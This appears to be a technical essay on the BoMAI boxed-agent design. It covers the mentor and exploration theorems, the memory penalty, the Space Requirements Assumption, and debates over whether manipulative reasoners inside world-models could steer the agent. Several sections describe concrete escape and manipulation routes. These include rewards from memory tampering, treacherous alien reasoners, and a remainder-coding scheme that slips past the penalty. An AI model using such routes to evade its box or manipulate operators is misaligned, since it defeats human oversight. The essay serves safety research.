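E[ Σ pᵢ² ] ≤ η · Ent(w) / ( w(mentor) · w(μ) )

Here pᵢ is the exploration probability in episode i, and w(mentor) is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior over pairs, the sum of w · log(1/w), and measures how much there is to learn. The proof has three steps.

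The mentor takes over with probability pᵢ, so BoMAI's expected information from episode i is at least pᵢ times IG. Since pᵢ is at most η times IG, that expected information is at least pᵢ²/η.

Next, the gains over a lifetime have a limited total. If a pair's weight goes from 1/8 to 1/4 and then to 1/2, the two logarithms add up to 2 bits, the same as a single jump from 1/8 to 1/2. No weight can exceed 1, so a pair with prior weight w can contribute at most log(1/w). The average of this bound over the prior is Ent(w).

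Both steps take expectations under BoMAI's own beliefs. Those beliefs include the pair of the real world and the real mentor, so the true expectation is at most the believed one divided by that pair's prior weight. This is why the two weights appear in the denominator.

If the prior had infinite entropy, there would be no limit on how much BoMAI could expect to learn, and it might keep calling the mentor at the same rate forever. Some priors have infinite entropy even though their weights have a finite sum. One example gives the nth model in a list a weight proportional to 1/(n · log² n). Whether a universal prior has finite entropy depends on how it encodes programs. The 2019 paper only required the entropy to be finite, but in 2021 Cohen and colleagues specified the prior fully and proved that its entropy is finite.

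The theorem implies that the exploration probability goes to zero, but not that the mentor ever stops taking over episodes. For example, the squares of the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum, but the expected number of mentor episodes is still infinite, with about 14 in the first million. If B is the bound on the sum of squares, the mentor controls at most an expected √(B · N) of the first N episodes. The mentor's expected share therefore shrinks toward zero, but because B is enormous, the bound guarantees a small share only once N is much larger than B.

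The theorem on the mentor's policy uses this decline in exploration to show that BoMAI's most probable world-model becomes accurate about mentor-led episodes. Suppose that model and the true one disagree by at least ε about the probability of some possible mentor-led episode. BoMAI must give that episode a noticeable probability, because at least one of the two models does and both have substantial weight. If the episode happened, the odds between the two models would shift by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε). BoMAI therefore expects to gain information and calls the mentor with a probability above some fixed positive number. But exploration probabilities go to zero, so disagreements of at least ε can occur in only finitely many episodes.

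This argument needs the true model to keep a substantial weight, since BoMAI would otherwise give too little probability to what the true model predicts. Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the weight of the true pair never falls below some positive number. This holds because the reciprocal of the weight does not rise on average when the data come from the truth, and a positive quantity with this property converges to a finite value. However, BoMAI cannot calculate the positive number, so it cannot use how little it expects to learn to work out how accurate its predictions are.

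For the agent's own policy, the proof treats the whole history as one long sequence and applies a 2009 theorem by Hutter that the most probable model's predictions converge to the truth. Once the mentor controls fewer than half of the episodes, any error in predicting the results of BoMAI's own plan causes an error at least half as large in the predictions for this sequence.

The last theorem combines the two results on prediction. Suppose the mentor would earn 60 in an episode, and BoMAI's predictions of total reward are off by at most 1 for both its own policy and the mentor's. The world-model then predicts at least 59 for the mentor. BoMAI chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, so the prediction for its own plan is also at least 59, and the plan actually earns at least 58. BoMAI can therefore fall short of the mentor by at most 2, and this gap shrinks to zero as the prediction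 errors do.

### What "human-level" means

In this theorem, "human-level" means only that BoMAI earns at least as much reward as one particular mentor would. If the mentor is bad at cancer research, BoMAI can be just as bad at it and still meet the guarantee. The comparison also starts from BoMAI's current position, so, like asymptotic optimality, it ignores earlier losses. If BoMAI's early mistakes have left the operators unwilling to give much reward, the mentor would face the same operators, and BoMAI could match the mentor while both did badly.

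Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to be vastly superhuman because it draws every conclusion that its observations support, which no human comes close to doing. They offer this as speculation. Christiano doubted in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that its performance would be impressive given how much computation it uses. BoMAI searches through exponentially many sequences of actions, and Christiano would bet on an equally large group of humans, who could do the same search or find something smarter. Someone with a near-perfect simulation of a human could also let it think for a long time. Cohen replied that practical versions would use rougher models and better search. Christiano's objection is a good one against BoMAI as a practical design, but it does not affect the theorem.

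The limited exploration theorem implies that BoMAI needs its human mentor less and less, so many copies could share one mentor. This answers the possible objection that building a human-level agent out of a human is circular. Once the users are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, they could dismiss the mentor, but they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

### Predictions that nobody tests

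The theorems guarantee accuracy only about the mentor's policy and the agent's own. BoMAI may therefore permanently miss a better strategy that neither it nor the mentor ever tries, as with the false threat in the lever example. This is a drawback of not trying everything, but it is worth accepting when the untried action is dangerous.

A mentor who acts also has an advantage over one who watches the agent and vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that some dangerous plans are so complex and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out, but also would not recognize the danger and so would not veto them. The mentor still has to be trustworthy and suited to the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery.

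The same paper tests the idea with Mentee, an agent that plans beyond a single episode and decides when to call a mentor by how much information it expects to gain. On a 10 × 10 grid, some cells gave a reward and others were traps, where an agent would lose 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee called the mentor in about 7% of steps. This is an easy test of safety because the mentor knew exactly where the traps were, but Mentee did more than imitate, since it outscored a mentor that otherwise moved at random.

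Mentee's exploration is safe, but Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. BoMAI has the same weakness. If its most probable world-model predicted a high reward for getting someone to tamper with the computer's memory, BoMAI would try this even when it wasn't exploring. Cohen considered having the mentor control a fixed number of episodes at the start, but acknowledged that BoMAI would then also take longer to predict its own behavior accurately.

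Christiano argued that a false promise of this kind can mislead the agent only finitely many times, because the false model loses weight with each attempt. So BoMAI would eventually stop trying to tamper with its memory even under an ordinary prior. Cohen agreed that off-policy errors could disappear in this way, but wanted a proof that did not rely on the agent doing something dangerous first. The prior therefore has to penalize such world-models before BoMAI acts on them.

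## The memory penalty and the proof that benign world-models win

The false prediction that tampering will be rewarded comes from a world-model that differs from the true one only in where it finds the reward. Cohen and colleagues describe both as short programs. The true program simulates the world until the operator enters an observation and a reward, then outputs both. The other simulates the world for a year longer and outputs the numbers that the computer's memory then holds for that step. As with Lever and Rest, evidence from ordinary episodes never distinguishes this stored-reward model from the true one.

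In the earlier example, 40 steps into a 100-step episode, the agent finds a message that would persuade the operator to leave and build a machine that takes over the world. According to the true world-model, sending it earns 0 over the remaining 60 steps, while carrying on earns 6. According to the stored-reward model, the machine has a year to change those 60 rewards from 0 to 1. Sending the message is then worth 60 times the plan's chance of success, which is more than 6 if that chance is above 10%.

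Cohen wrote in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that it took months to notice the stored-reward model. There may be others like it, so the proof has to cover every world-model in which actions in an episode can affect that episode's rewards through the outside world. The main idea is that such a world-model has to track the outside world during the episode, which takes extra memory. A prior that penalizes memory can therefore count against all such models without anyone having to list them.

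### A machine with two phases

To make memory scarce during an episode, Cohen and colleagues represent a world-model as a Turing machine with two work tapes. One tape has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and the other has no limit. The machine alternates between two phases.

1. Between episodes, the machine can use both work tapes for any length of time, but it cannot write any output.
2. When the machine moves on to the first action of a new episode, the head of the unlimited tape stops moving. This leaves only the ℓ cells of the limited tape for calculation.
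3. The machine reads the episode's actions one at a time, and writes an observation and a reward for each before it moves on to the next.
4. After the last action of the episode, the output tape locks and the unlimited tape becomes available again.

If an episode lasts an hour, the true program needs to simulate only the room during that hour. The outside world can stay frozen on the unlimited tape, because nothing outside can affect the room until the door opens. When the episode ends, the program moves the outside world forward by an hour and puts the operator back into it.

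A program for the stored-reward model must write the reward for each step before it reads the next action, and that reward depends on what happens outside over the following year. The program therefore has to model both the room and the outside world within the ℓ cells. Computing the rewards between episodes would not help much, because the program would have to carry the rewards for every sequence of actions the agent might take into the episode on the limited tape.

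The prior weight of a world-model ν that runs on machine T with ℓ cells is

w(ν) ∝ v(T) · b^ℓ

Here v(T) is the program weight, which is larger for simpler machines, and b is the memory penalty. Running time is not penalized. Suppose, with unrealistically small numbers, that simulating the room takes 1,000 cells and simulating the outside world takes another 200. If b is 1/2, the extra memory reduces the stored-reward model's starting weight by a factor of 2^200. Even if its program were 50 bits shorter than the true model's, its starting weight would still be lower by a factor of 2^150, and ordinary episodes would never close the gap.

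### When a world-model counts as benign

Intuitively, a world-model is benign if its rewards are not caused by outside events that the agent brings about. To apply this idea, Cohen and colleagues match the rewards to something that real events can cause, because a world-model's reward is itself a symbol on a tape, and nothing outside the room causes it.

- A *feature* F is a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world. It need not apply to every state, but it must give a value at least once between any two consecutive actions. The reward that the operator has just typed is a feature.
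- A world-model *models* F if, for every sequence of actions and every step, its reward has the same probability distribution as F would have in the real world after those actions.
- A world-model is *benign* if it models a feature that does not depend causally on any outside event that itself depends on the actions of the current episode.

If a world-model models F, maximizing reward according to it is the same as maximizing F in the real world. The true world-model is benign because the operator enters each reward before the door opens. The stored-reward model is not benign because it outputs what the memory contains a year later, which is too late to count as a feature and would depend on outside events anyway. A world-model also fails to be benign if its rewards don't correspond to anything recognizable.

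Taken literally, however, the definition excludes almost nothing. The computer in the room records the agent's actions, and the room contains plenty of random noise, such as the motion of air molecules. One could combine the two into a feature that equals 1 with exactly the probability that the memory would show a 1 a year after those actions. This artificial feature depends only on the room, and the stored-reward model matches it perfectly. Cohen and colleagues must therefore have natural features in mind, such as what the operator typed, but the definition does not specify which features are natural.

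### Why heavier world-models rarely take the lead

The first half of the proof is only about memory. By Lemma 1 of the conference paper, as b goes to 0, the probability goes to 1 that from some episode onward the most probable world-model never uses more memory than the true world-model μ.

1. Combine all the world-models that use more memory than μ into a single predictor, ρ, which averages their predictions by weight. Its prior weight, w(ρ), is the sum of theirs.
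2. If one of these heavier world-models has the largest posterior weight, then ρ also has more weight than μ, because ρ includes it. It is therefore enough to show that ρ rarely overtakes μ.
3. Since ρ starts out behind, it can overtake μ only by giving a higher probability to what actually happens. But the observations come from μ, so this requires luck. The chance that ρ's probability for the history ever reaches c times μ's is at most 1/c. In the same way, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games without borrowing has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100.
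4. The chance that ρ ever overtakes μ is therefore at most w(ρ)/w(μ).
5. Every world-model in ρ has at least one more factor of b than μ has, so this ratio goes to 0 as b does.

Changing b also changes how BoMAI behaves, and so which observations it gets. This does not affect the argument, because ρ and μ both predict what follows the same actions, and the probabilities of the actions cancel when the two are compared.

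Cohen and colleagues state only the limit, but their argument also gives an explicit bound. Suppose μ has program weight v(μ) and uses ℓ cells, so that its prior weight is proportional to v(μ) · b^ℓ. All the program weights together add up to at most 1. The heavier world-models, which use ℓ + 1 cells or more, therefore have a total weight of at most

b^(ℓ+1) + b^(ℓ+2) + … = b^(ℓ+1) / (1 − b)

Dividing this by the weight of μ gives

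chance of failure ≤ b / ((1 − b) · v(μ))

The factor b^ℓ has canceled, so the bound depends on how simple the true program is but not on how much memory it needs. If v(μ) is 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, then b must be about 10^−303 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. Each extra memory cell then penalizes a world-model by about 1,007 bits of evidence. Of these, 1,000 make up for the small program weight of μ and 7 bring the chance of failure down to 1%.

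This value of b is sufficient, but it may not be necessary. The calculation allows for every heavier program being a serious competitor, whereas most of them predict badly and would drop out quickly even with a much milder penalty. The bound covers the agent's whole life, so with 99% probability no world-model heavier than μ ever takes the lead, even in the first episode. The leading world-model still takes time to become accurate.

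### What the penalty costs

A million memory cells (125 kilobytes) is far too little to simulate a room with a person in it. Yet at a penalty of 1,007 bits per cell, a world-model that uses a million cells must out-predict one that uses none by about a billion bits before it can rank higher. If it gained 1,000 bits per one-hour episode, with episodes running day and night, this would take about 115 years.

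A small b delays BoMAI's learning but does not prevent it. Wei Dai pointed out in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, about an earlier form of the penalty, that it applies to each world-model only once, while the advantage of predicting better grows with every episode. The penalty's lasting effect is on the choice between world-models that predict equally well, which the proof relies on.

Nobody knows v(μ), so nobody can calculate how small b has to be. The 1,000 bits are only an example, and with 10,000 bits the penalty per cell would be 10,007 bits. Designers who overestimate the length of the true program lose time but keep the guarantee. If they underestimate it, they may lose the guarantee without noticing, because a BoMAI that plans with the stored-reward model behaves normally until it finds a promising way to tamper with the memory.

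Cohen advised the designers to "approach from below" by starting with a penalty so severe that BoMAI's most probable world-model produces only random bits, which is useless but harmless, and then relaxing it. Wei Dai objected that the designers could still go too far unless they knew how wide the range of safe and useful values was. Wei Dai was also unsure whether any value would make BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to answer a question like how to build a safe AGI without such restrictions.

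Cohen then suggested leaving the penalty at a safe value and speeding up learning in another way. Once BoMAI had enough data for human-level performance, the designers would exclude all world-models that use less than some minimum amount of computation, and raise the minimum until BoMAI reached that level. This could avoid the long wait, and a similar minimum could apply to memory. But the method is safe only if dangerous world-models always need more computation or memory than their benign counterparts by at least a constant factor, and nobody has proved that they do.

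### The assumption that completes the proof

Lemma 1 limits how much memory the leading world-model uses, but it does not show that a world-model within this limit is benign. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on an assumption. They call a world-model ε-accurate on-policy if, under the agent's policy, the probability it assigns to any future event differs from μ's by at most ε. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy uses more memory than μ, with probability 1.

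The Eventual Benignity Theorem states that, with probability approaching 1 as b goes to 0, BoMAI's most probable world-model is benign from some episode onward. The proof is short, given the assumption.

1. By Hutter's 2009 theorem, the most probable world-model eventually becomes ε-accurate on-policy and stays so, with probability 1.
2. By Lemma 1, it eventually never uses more memory than μ, with a probability that approaches 1 as b goes to 0.
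3. Suppose that both of these hold and the most probable world-model is still non-benign in some late episode. By the assumption, it uses more memory than μ, which contradicts step 2.
4. The probability that BoMAI's world-model eventually stays benign is therefore at least as high as the probability in Lemma 1.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. They say all results in computer science rely on this assumption.

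The argument for the Space Requirements Assumption is that any accurate world-model has to simulate the room, and simulating the outside world at the same time takes extra memory. This is convincing for the stored-reward model, but less so for world-models that are non-benign in some other way. The true world-model, μ, has to be exactly right about every possible action, including messages that neither the agent nor the mentor will ever send, while a rival has to be accurate only about what they actually do. A rival might therefore use less memory than μ by modelling the operator's reaction to unusual messages crudely. Many such world-models would be harmless, but the argument about the outside world doesn't show that all of them are. Whether world-models that contain goal-directed reasoners need more memory than μ is a separate dispute.

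Many programs make exactly the same predictions, and μ can be any of them. Choosing the one that needs the least memory makes the assumption easier to satisfy. But a program that saves memory may have to be more complicated, for example because it compresses what it stores. Its program weight v(μ) is then smaller, so the bound requires a smaller b.

### Evidence from ten test environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for reinforcement learning with a public leaderboard. They tested a simpler claim, that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They measured an environment's size by its state dimension, the number of variables that describe its state, and an agent's memory by the width of the widest hidden layer in its neural network. For each environment, they picked the narrowest network among agents that scored above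 the median on the leaderboard as of September 3, 2019. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw images.

| Environment | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
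| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Wider networks tend to go with larger environments. Cohen and colleagues present this pattern mainly to show that researchers can test the assumption, and do not claim that it settles the matter.

It is weak evidence even for the simpler claim. These networks mostly choose actions or estimate their value, so they are not world-models. The width of a layer is also only a rough stand-in for memory, and the people who submitted the agents had little reason to make their networks as small as possible. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the environment's dimension, since the two BipedalWalker environments have the same dimension but one network is four times as wide as the other. Two of the dimensions also look wrong. In Gym, Walker2d gives the agent 17 numbers at each step and Ant gives it 111. With that correction, Ant is by far the largest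 environment in the table, but its network is little more than a quarter as wide as the one for the easier BipedalWalker environment.

The evidence is weaker still for the Space Requirements Assumption, which compares a simulation of the room with a simulation of both the room and the outside world. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs of environments where one's state space strictly contains the other's, but they found no existing data on this. Even a perfect trend would not establish the assumption, because it covers every accurate non-benign world-model, and a single low-memory exception could break the proof.

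### The earlier proof with a time penalty

The first versions of the proof penalized time instead of memory. In the May 2019 version, Cohen and colleagues allowed each world-model a certain number of computation steps per episode, plus a fixed number of extra steps over its lifetime, and multiplied its prior weight by a factor below 1 for each step in the per-episode allowance. A program that exceeded its total allowance halted.

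The time penalty alone did not separate the two world-models. The true program also has to simulate the outside world, though only later, to predict what the operator will be like in the next episode. A stored-reward program could reuse its simulation of the coming year over successive episodes. Cohen and colleagues therefore added an amnesia chamber. At the end of an episode, the operator entered an antechamber and, with a fixed probability p, had to take a drug to erase their memory of the episode before leaving.

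The true program learned whether the operator had taken the drug, and only then simulated the following year. The stored-reward program had to output its rewards earlier, so it had to simulate that year based on a guess. A wrong guess wasted some of that work. For example, if p is 1/2 and each wrong guess wastes 1,000 steps, the program loses an average of 500 steps per episode, however it guesses. These losses add up over episodes and eventually exceed the fixed reserve, so the stored-reward program needs a larger allowance per episode than the true one. A severe enough penalty then gives it less weight than the true program.

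This proof relied on two assumptions that Cohen later dropped:

- The Useless Computation Assumption was that a program always loses at least some fixed amount of time when it guesses wrongly about the drug. A clever program might reuse part of the work, but not all of it.
- The No Grue Assumption was that a world-model that follows one rule for some actions or times and a noticeably different rule for others has a lower prior weight than one that follows a single rule throughout. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards.

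Cohen and colleagues also assumed that the only short description of an accurate world-model's behavior is that it simulates some feature of the real world. They counted two rules as similar if the same short English sentence, without anything like "if" or "until", could describe both. This criterion is vague, as they acknowledged, but it was an attempt to exclude artificial features like the one built from a record of actions and random noise.

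Christiano had found a more serious problem in the first version of the prior, which weighted a Turing machine by the length of its shortest description but ignored the time needed to construct the machine from that description. Suppose that simulating the real world takes 10^15 steps per episode and each step cuts a world-model's weight by 0.1%. The total penalty is a factor of about e^(10^12), or more than a trillion bits. But a short description can specify a machine that stores a table of correct predictions for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions. This machine avoids nearly all of the penalty by looking up its answers, and its description is only slightly longer than that of the physics.

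The time penalty would therefore have no effect until N was too large for even a trillion-bit program to specify. Cohen accepted the point and changed the prior to depend on the number of internal states in the machine, which gives machines with large tables less prior weight.

In February 2020, Cohen announced that the published conference version had a new prior, "totally different, and much better", which made the amnesia-inducing drug unnecessary. The new proof is simpler, but its Space Requirements Assumption has to cover everything covered by the assumptions it replaced. Christiano had doubted that excluding memory-based world-models was enough, since many other things could cause the same kind of trouble. The new proof covers those too, but only by assuming that each needs more memory than the true world-model.

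### Changes in the 2021 version

A machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling their number has the same effect as adding one memory cell. A penalty on the limited tape alone would therefore miss some of a program's memory. In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues define the memory of a world-model as

Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S

where S is the number of states. The prior weight is proportional to b^Space(ν) / (S² · N), where N is the number of machines with S states. Dividing by N shares out the weight among all these machines, and dividing by S² keeps the total finite.

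Without the two phases, the new prior can also be used outside BoMAI to measure how complex a string of bits is when memory is scarce. The string's complexity is the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the probability that a machine drawn at random from the prior prints it. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the problem of finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function, but they leave a formal study to others.

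Lemma 1 becomes Lemma 4, and both it and the theorem still hold, but the explicit bound does not carry over because log₂ S is usually not a whole number. Suppose μ has 1,000 states and a rival has 1,001 states and the same number of tape cells. The rival uses only 0.0014 cells more than μ. With b at 10^−303, this cuts the rival's weight to about 37%, whereas a whole extra cell would cut it by a factor of 10^303. The penalty still excludes such rivals as b goes to 0, but b must now be far smaller for the same argument to work. Rounding log₂ S up to a whole number would restore the earlier bound, because any machine that used more memory than μ would then use at least one full cell more.

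## Manipulative reasoners inside a world-model and whether the penalty excludes them

The stored-reward model is wrong about where rewards come from, but nothing inside it is trying to mislead BoMAI. A manipulative world-model contains a goal-directed reasoner that shapes the predictions to influence what BoMAI does. The reasoner's goal may extend beyond the episode, where BoMAI's goal ends, and it may be willing to wait centuries for a result.

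Suppose an operator asks for a research proposal, and two possible answers would earn total rewards of 80 and 78 in the episode. The second answer contains an idea that would lead the operator to build a machine that serves the reasoner a year later. The true world-model predicts 80 and 78, so BoMAI gives the first answer, which is harmless. A manipulative world-model might predict 0 for the harmless answer and 78 for the harmful one. BoMAI would then give the harmful answer and receive 78, as predicted.

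BoMAI wants nothing outside the room in either case, but for the same reason it has no motive to avoid the harmful answer.

The true world-model also contains a reasoner, because it simulates the operator. A world-model is manipulative only if its reasoner controls the predictions. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* notes that a program that already describes people with goals may need few extra bits to describe a planner with goals of its own. According to the same essay, nobody knows how to prove that manipulative programs are more complex than harmless ones. With such a proof, designers would only have to pick the simplest program that fits the data.

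### A world-model that hides the better options

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a manipulative world-model that evidence might never expose. It works as follows.

1. For any action that the mentor might take, the program simulates the result and reports it honestly.
2. Among all other actions, the reasoner picks one that suits its own plans and earns at least as much as the mentor's best action. The program reports this result honestly too.
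3. For every remaining action, the program reports an empty observation and a reward of 0, without simulating anything.

BoMAI then takes the action the reasoner picked. The program's predictions about mentor-led episodes and about BoMAI's own plan are correct, and BoMAI does at least as well as the mentor, as the theorem on human-level intelligence requires. The only errors are the false zeros, which BoMAI never tests because they concern actions that look worthless. Christiano had argued that overestimating reward can mislead the agent only finitely many times, but this program never overestimates it. Shah thought the program could plausibly remain the most probable world-model forever.

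Shah also suggested that the program might save computation, since the true world-model has to work out the result of every possible action. Cohen answered that the penalty counts only the computation for actions that occur, so skipping the others doesn't reduce the penalty.

Cohen's main reply distinguished two cases. If the reasoner picks actions for their effects on the outside world, the rewards in the world-model depend on outside events that the actions cause. The program must then simulate those events, which the proof already assumes takes extra computation. If the reasoner picks actions on some other basis, the world-model is benign, so manipulation is not a concern. Shah accepted this. The reply works if the reasoner plans during the episode, but the published design also lets programs compute between episodes.

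### Whether betrayal makes a program longer or slower

Most of the 2019 discussion about reasoners concerned the earlier time penalty. Wei Dai started from the fact that exactly simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer generally takes time exponential in the system's size. Describing just 300 particles with two states each takes 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Under that penalty, a program that simulated the room from the laws of physics would therefore start with a minuscule weight.

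Wei Dai worried that the most probable world-model would instead contain an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and has invented fast ways to predict the operator. The superintelligence would eventually get BoMAI to print something that takes control of the operator's mind, and then take over our universe. Cohen awarded this line of argument $120, the largest prize in the discussion.

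Cohen replied by comparing two programs. The plain program predicts the operator with the aliens' algorithm. The treacherous program simulates aliens who decide to use that algorithm, runs the algorithm, and also works out when to betray BoMAI. The extra computation makes the treacherous program slower, so it gets less weight.

Wei Dai agreed that the treacherous program is slower but argued that it may be much shorter. In Dai's example, a robot stranded on a planet without technology must reach another star. A program that listed solutions to every problem on the way would be enormously long. The shortest program that would succeed is probably a general intelligence with some goal that requires interstellar travel, which solves the problems as they come up. Similarly, a reasoner with a motive to predict the operator may take fewer bits to specify than the prediction algorithm it would invent.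 And if the time penalty is mild enough for a very slow simulation of physics ever to rank first, it barely penalizes the treacherous program for being slow.

Christiano made the same point about scientific knowledge. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down and a good fast approximation takes a million. A program that contains the approximation starts with a 999,000-bit disadvantage against one that contains only the laws and derives the approximation by reasoning. Cohen did not dispute this, but answered that "do science" is still a shorter program than "do science, then betray". Christiano asked for a way to search for approximations that would beat every goal-directed reasoner on either speed or simplicity. Cohen had no complete example, but expected one to exist because the most useful algorithms people have found tend to have short descriptions.

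This is the central disagreement, and Christiano's side looks stronger under a time penalty. Exhaustive search is short but far too slow, while a fast search needs good judgment about what to try, which is most of what makes a reasoner intelligent. Wei Dai's robot also suggests why such a reasoner would often be treacherous. Many long-term goals give a reasoner some reason to predict well until it has influence, while only a few goals amount to predicting well for its own sake.

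Cohen had also argued that whatever method the aliens used to make predictions, a program could use the same method without the aliens. Wei Dai answered that the aliens would look for worlds that were both possible and worthwhile to take over, and would then need research equivalent to our physics, biology and neuroscience to predict them. Cohen agreed that such a tailored method might take longer to describe than a program that starts by using it and later betrays BoMAI. That left speed as Cohen's main defense. Cohen was 75% confident that having to evolve life in a simulated universe causes a drastic slowdown, and 97% confident that running an algorithm inside another program makes it at least twice as slow. The aliens would also have to guess how severe BoMAI's time penalty is. If they guessed too low, they would choose methods that are too slow, and if they guessed too high, they would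 sacrifice too much accuracy.

Christiano doubted that a slowdown was inevitable. He argued that a small flaw in the simulated physics might let the inhabitants run code directly on the underlying machine, as hackers do when they exploit a memory error. But in BoMAI's prior, each world-model is a Turing machine with a fixed set of rules. Its inhabitants cannot add rules, so they have to simulate any new algorithm with the existing ones, which takes extra steps. Christiano accepted that full speed is possible only on some kinds of machine, and that designers could choose a different kind if it helped with safety.

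Wei Dai then suggested that the program could have its most heavily used routines built in from the start. Cohen replied that each built-in routine makes the program longer. A program with everything built in is the plain program with a betrayal added, so it is longer than the plain program. Christiano answered that building in the innermost part of one loop would be enough. For example, if a program spends 99.9% of its steps in a built-in loop, running everything else ten times more slowly raises its total running time by only 0.9%.

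The percentage is misleading, however, because the penalty applies to every step. In Christiano's lookup-table example, an episode takes 10^15 steps and each step cuts the weight by 0.1%. An extra 0.9% is 9 trillion steps, which adds a penalty of about 13 billion bits. The reasoner would have to invent something faster than any harmless program of similar length, and being nearly as fast would not help. Cohen asked for a specific loop that would achieve this, but Christiano turned to the more basic problem that lookup tables could avoid the time penalty.

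Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that manipulative reasoners would dominate the first version of the prior, and conceded that this was very high for practical purposes.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives further reasons to doubt that any time penalty would be enough. A human brain does a roughly constant amount of processing for each thing a person says or does, so a penalty that lets a program keep running cannot exclude human-like intelligence. If betrayal requires one very large computation, such as cracking a password, the program can spread the work over many steps. A time penalty might even favor reasoners, because they can decide what is worth computing.

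### One leading world-model or a coalition

Cohen's one-in-five estimate would have been higher if BoMAI planned with the mixture. Cohen expected that manipulators could take over a mixture with a combined weight of a tenth or even a fiftieth. Suppose harmless world-models with 98% of the weight predict total rewards of 80 for one answer and 79.9 for another, while manipulative ones with the remaining 2% predict 0 and 100. The mixture then predicts 78.4 for the first answer and 80.3 for the second, so BoMAI would choose the second, which is the one the manipulators favor.

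BoMAI plans with only the most probable world-model, so each manipulator would have to reach first place by itself and could not combine its weight with others. Otherwise, manipulators might cooperate. In the exchange under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano imagines civilizations in different programs that expect to compete mainly with each other. They bargain early in their history and use only enough resources to jointly dominate the posterior.

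Christiano did not think that using a single world-model would help much. The top-ranked program often ranks first because it happens to be slightly easier to compress than its rivals, so picking it is much like drawing a program at random from the prior. If manipulators had 90% of the weight, the top program would be a manipulator about 90% of the time. Cohen had not realized that Christiano thought a single manipulative program could plausibly have the largest share. So the design gives real protection if manipulators have a small share of the total weight, but little if they have most of it.

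### Planning between episodes

The memory penalty in the published design does not apply to anything a program does between episodes. A reasoner could therefore do all its planning then and carry only a short instruction into the next episode. The following analysis is based on Cohen and colleagues' definitions and does not summarize a published objection.

Storing the message that the reasoner wants BoMAI to print could take thousands of memory cells, but another method needs fewer. Any message can be read as a number and divided by 2^20, which leaves one of about a million possible remainders. A good answer can be phrased in so many ways that, for each remainder, some of the phrasings leave it. Suppose also that the mentor never earns more than 65 in an episode. The program could then work as follows.

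1. Between episodes, the reasoner takes each remainder in turn. It works out the best answer BoMAI could give whose first message leaves that remainder, and what the operator would later do because of it.
2. It chooses the remainder with the outcome it likes best and writes this on the limited tape, which takes 20 cells.
3. During the episode, the program simulates only the room. It reports rewards honestly until their total reaches 65. After that it reports 0, unless the first message left the chosen remainder.
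4. BoMAI sees that only answers with this remainder can earn more than 65, so it gives the best of them. The predicted rewards arrive, and the program's predictions about the mentor are also correct.

The reasoner can choose among about a million plans, and its program never simulates the outside world during an episode. Cohen's reply to Shah does not cover this case, because the rewards depend on a forecast the reasoner made before the episode, not on outside events that the episode's actions cause. Before accepting Cohen's reply, Shah had made a similar point, that the false zeros do not depend causally on such events.

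The definition of a benign world-model has the same gap. The program's rewards match an artificial feature of the real world, which is whatever the operator typed, cut off at 65 unless the first message leaves a certain remainder. Read literally, the definition counts this program as benign, so the Eventual Benignity Theorem would be true but give no protection against it. If only natural features count, the program is not benign, and the proof requires it to use more memory than the true world-model, μ.

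The penalty may well not exclude this program. Suppose that the program needs 50 cells to store the remainder, add up the rewards and apply the test. At the earlier example's penalty of 1,007 bits per cell, these cells add about 50,000 bits, which the program could never offset with better predictions because it never predicts better than μ. But unlike μ, the program can save memory by simulating only crudely how the operator would react to messages that nobody will ever send. Simulating the room takes far more than a million cells, so a saving of less than 0.005% would offset the extra 50. The program would then use no more memory than μ, and the Space Requirements Assumption would be false.

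The theorem's conclusion could still hold. A harmless program could save the same memory and leave out the remainder test. It would use 50 fewer cells than the manipulative program and make the same predictions about everything that actually happens, so it would always have more weight if the penalty were severe enough. Cohen compares the plain and treacherous programs in the same way, but using time instead of memory.

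Cohen's side of the argument is stronger here than it was in 2019. Because computation time carries no penalty, a harmless program can search exhaustively between episodes for a compact simulation of the room. Such a search takes very few bits to write and doesn't need an intelligent reasoner to guide it.

However, the reasoner might not need any extra memory. A compact simulation that handles unlikely messages crudely will get some of them wrong. If there are a million equally compact simulations that agree about everything likely to happen but differ in their errors, the reasoner can load the one whose errors steer BoMAI toward the answer it wants. This gives the reasoner as much choice as the remainder did. A harmless search would load one of the same simulations regardless of its errors. The memory penalty is the same for both programs, so the shorter one has more weight.

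Such convenient errors may not exist. The simulation has to be right about anything the mentor might plausibly type, but to be useful to the reasoner it also has to underrate good answers that may differ only slightly from the mentor's. A compact simulation of a person would probably need extra memory to react normally to one phrasing and absurdly to another. This makes manipulation harder, but the claim is much weaker than the Space Requirements Assumption.

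### Whether programs with reasoners are shorter

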